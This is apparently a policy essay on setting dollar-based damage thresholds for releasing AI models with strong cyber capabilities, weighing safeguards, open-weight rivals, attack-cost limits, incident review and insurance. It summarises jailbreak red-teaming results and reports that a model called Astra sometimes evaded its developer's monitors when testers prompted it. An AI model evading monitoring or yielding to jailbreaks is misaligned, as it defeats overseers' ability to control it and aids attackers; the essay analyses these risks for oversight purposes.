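If safeguards prevent a share s of the damage a model would otherwise add, the rest is

added damage with safeguards = added damage without safeguards × (1 − s)

A model that would add $100 billion in damage a year without safeguards adds $40 billion if safeguards prevent 60% of that damage. A developer that can justify an estimate of 60% therefore passes the test easily, so s, the share of damage that safeguards prevent, may affect the result more than any of the hacking tests.

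A safety test's refusal rate is not a reliable estimate of s, because attackers can try again after a refusal. OpenAI tested Astra with a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals could still prevent less than 91.5% of the damage. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

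The same figure could also make the safeguards look weaker than they are. OpenAI used prompts that other models had written to defeat its earlier models, and ran the test without the separate systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. Four outside companies tested the model with its safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attack code, and the company added protections against them.

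We need to know how much damage the attackers who get past the safeguards would do. Suppose the safeguards stop 90% of criminals, but the 10% who get through are the most skilled and would have caused 60% of the damage. The safeguards then prevent only 40% of it. A refusal test can't show this because it counts refused prompts, and the same number could come from amateurs or a ransomware gang.

One model can also need several values of s. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable in its ordinary version, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the access program for vetted defenders. An attacker who took over a vetted user's account would therefore face much weaker restrictions. OpenAI lists stolen accounts as a threat and requires individual members to turn on extra account security, but anyone estimating the added damage would still have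 to guess how often attackers take over these accounts.

Monitoring can also fail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to try. Such evasion matters mainly for attacks the model carries out on its own, which are the attacks California's definition of catastrophic risk covers.

### When a downloadable model catches up

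A model adds damage only while attackers have nothing equally good to use instead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber capability in October 2026. (Open-weight models are the ones anyone can download.)

Suppose a closed model adds damage at a rate of $100 billion a year, and an open-weight model that is a perfect substitute arrives after six and a half months. The closed model adds about $54 billion before the substitute arrives and nothing afterward. If its safeguards prevent 60% of that damage, it adds about $22 billion. To add $100 billion in its first year, it would have to add damage at a rate of about $185 billion a year for those six and a half months, with its safeguards in place.

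This is good for the closed model's developer but not for victims. If the open-weight model has no working safeguards, annual losses rise from $40 billion to $100 billion above the baseline. The open-weight model causes the extra $60 billion, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that nobody can withdraw such a model. Some open-weight models refuse very little in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks SaferAI gave it.

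If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model with Astra's cyber capabilities would arrive in March or early April 2027, though that date is quite uncertain. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, but warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps closed models had made that spring. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

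A similar test score also doesn't make two models perfect substitutes. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short hacking tasks but nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. Criminals planning a long attack might keep using the closed model for months after an open-weight model catches up on short tasks.

Developers may have little warning of a rival's release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), one week after OpenAI's first statement about Astra, Z.ai announced that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at hacking that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it worked on safety. An estimate of Astra's added damage made in early August could easily have used the wrong release date for a strong open-weight competitor.

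In the example, restricting the closed model until the open-weight one arrives prevents up to $54 billion of losses and gives companies time to fix their software. This delay is valuable even if attackers eventually get the same capabilities. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western intelligence agencies that keeping such capabilities out of attackers' hands is no longer possible, which may be true in the long run.

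OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A dollar estimate would be useful here, since "meaningfully" could mean $1 million a year or $10 billion.

### Why use dollars at all?

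A dollar trigger's main advantage is that it limits harm directly. The Frontier Model Forum accepts in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society, but thinks they are currently too hard to apply.

Capability thresholds can miss a model that does a lot of ordinary harm. Suppose a model is very bad at finding new software flaws but very good at persuading people to send money to strangers. It could add $100 billion a year in fraud losses without ever coming close to OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of its member companies' cyber thresholds, only Meta's refers to economic damage from fraud and scams.

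Dollars also make different risks comparable. Amazon's threshold is whether a model would let a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new flaws. One of Meta's thresholds is whether a model can take over a well-protected corporate network without help. It isn't obvious which is stricter, but estimates of expected losses would put both on the same scale. The Frontier Model Forum also leaves open how to compare a little help for many beginners with a lot of help for one very dangerous group. Dollar estimates would at least allow a comparison of the expected losses.

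A developer could also weigh the damage against the cost of preventing it. If nothing else changes, a one-month delay to a model that adds $100 billion a year in damage avoids about $8 billion in losses. That might not justify the delay, but without a damage estimate, the discussion tends to focus on whether $8 billion in lost revenue is a lot for the developer.

### How to get under the limit

The strongest objection is that developers could choose assumptions that give them the answer they want. Suppose an honest estimate is $150 billion a year. If the developer lowers its figures for existing losses, the percentage increase, the share of damage that gets past safeguards and the time until a rival model arrives by just 10% each, the estimate becomes

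$150 billion × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ $98 billion

The model now passes, and an outsider would struggle to show that any of the changes was wrong, because each is much smaller than the uncertainty in the figure it changes. The developer might be acting in good faith, since people who have spent two years on a model will naturally find the assumptions that let it pass more convincing.

A dollar estimate can also look more precise than it is. A model passes at an estimated $98 billion and fails at $102 billion, even though the 90% interval in the earlier example runs from about $10 billion to $300 billion. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have a lot of data and understand how aircraft fail. Developers release each model only once, and the criminals who use it will change their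 methods when defenses improve.

But capability thresholds also leave room for judgment. OpenAI had to decide whether Astra could attack "many" hardened systems and whether its safeguards "sufficiently" reduced the risk. With a dollar estimate, critics could at least see the developer's assumptions and dispute them, for example by arguing that safeguards would prevent 30% of the damage rather than 60%.

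This seems to me a good reason to publish dollar estimates and a poor reason to let them decide a release automatically.

### Capability thresholds based on risk estimates

A regulator could use the dollar estimate to choose a capability threshold, instead of making a new estimate for every release. It would first work out what a model would have to do to add about $100 billion a year in damage. Suppose the model would have to take over a typical mid-sized company's defended network in half of its attempts, for less than $500 per attempt. Developers would then test whether their models could do that.

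SaferAI's risk models, which connect test scores to yearly losses, could help choose the threshold. Any error in the estimate would still affect the rule, but it would affect every developer in the same way, and no developer could adjust the estimate for a model it wanted to release. The threshold would have to change, perhaps once a year, as defenses improved and rival models appeared.

The tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI retired two of its older hacking tests because models had become too good at them, and ExploitBench can't distinguish Astra from a better model because Astra already has a perfect score. The Frontier Model Forum says that most company thresholds concern help for less skilled attackers and rarely mention highly skilled groups, who may be able to do the most harm. A threshold based on expected losses would have to include both kinds of attacker.

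### A limit on the cost of an attack

A regulator could instead set a trigger on how cheaply a model can carry out a standard attack. Developers can measure this before release:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

AISI estimates that its 32-step simulated company attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $2,000. If a model costs $85 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, each success costs about $142.

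Cost matters because it determines which victims are worth attacking. Suppose 1 in 100 attempts on small businesses succeeds and earns the criminal $5,000, so an attempt is worth $50 on average. AISI found that the same amount of model use on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $85 the criminal loses money on each attempt, at $46 there is almost no profit, and at $1.19 it makes sense to attack every small business in the country. (The models weren't equally capable, so their success rates would differ in practice.)

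Costs can fall quickly. Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A price cut could push a model that was under the limit at release over it a year later, so the rule would need to specify what happens then.

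A cost limit is still a poor measure of damage. An attack that costs $100 to carry out might steal a company's entire customer database or only files of little value. The limit also leaves out attacks that were always cheap, such as phishing.

### Review after an incident

Regulators could also wait for a serious attack and then decide whether the developer must restrict the model. They would know roughly how large the loss was instead of having to forecast it, but they would still face the difficulty of estimating what would have happened without the model.

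The other problem is delay. Suppose a model adds $100 billion of damage a year, and it takes three months to discover the first large attack and another three to complete the review. By then the model has added $50 billion, and a comparable open-weight model may be two weeks away. Review can't undo the release of an open-weight model. It works best for a model that its developer hosts, because the developer can change the safeguards or cut off access.

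OpenAI's gradual release of Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities is a milder version of this approach, since the company can watch a small group before admitting more users. But vetted defenders don't represent the criminals who might use the model later, so a first month without damage would be weak evidence that a wider release is safe.

### Insurance

A law could require developers to insure themselves against damage from their models. Insurers would have a financial reason to estimate that damage realistically, and developers with better safeguards might pay lower premiums.

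However, the premium would reflect what the insurer expects to pay, which could be far less than the damage. If a model adds $100 billion in damage a year but courts hold the developer liable for only 1% of it, the insurer would expect to pay $1 billion a year. The premium could fall because safeguards improved, but it could also fall because a court ruled in the developer's favor, which wouldn't reduce the damage to victims.

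Insurers also have the same poor data as everyone else, and they would limit how much they pay. A $100 billion payout would use up about six years of worldwide cyber premiums at the level GlobalData forecasts for 2026. Mandatory insurance could cover ordinary losses, but a government would probably have to cover the largest ones.

### What an outsider can check

| Trigger | Fairly easy to check | Hard to check |
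|---|---|---|
| Dollar estimate | The arithmetic, and how much the answer changes with other assumptions | Future users, victims and rivals; the share of damage that safeguards prevent |
| Capability threshold | Test scores, if the evaluator has the tests and access to the model | Whether the tests resemble real attacks; vague terms such as "hardened" |
| Limit on attack cost | Published prices and the cost of repeating a test | What attackers actually pay; the cost with safeguards off |
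| Review after an incident | The date of the attack and many of the victim's costs | Logs of the model's use; the loss without the model |
| Insurance | Whether a policy exists, what it excludes and how much it covers | How the insurer calculated the premium |

Most of these checks require the developer's cooperation. Irregular could test Astra before release because OpenAI gave it access, and the public learned the results from OpenAI's system card. An outsider who wanted to verify the decision to release Astra would need a version without safeguards, the private tests and the internal Safeguards Report. The yearly audits in Illinois may not verify such decisions either, because an auditor could approve the paperwork without repeating any tests.
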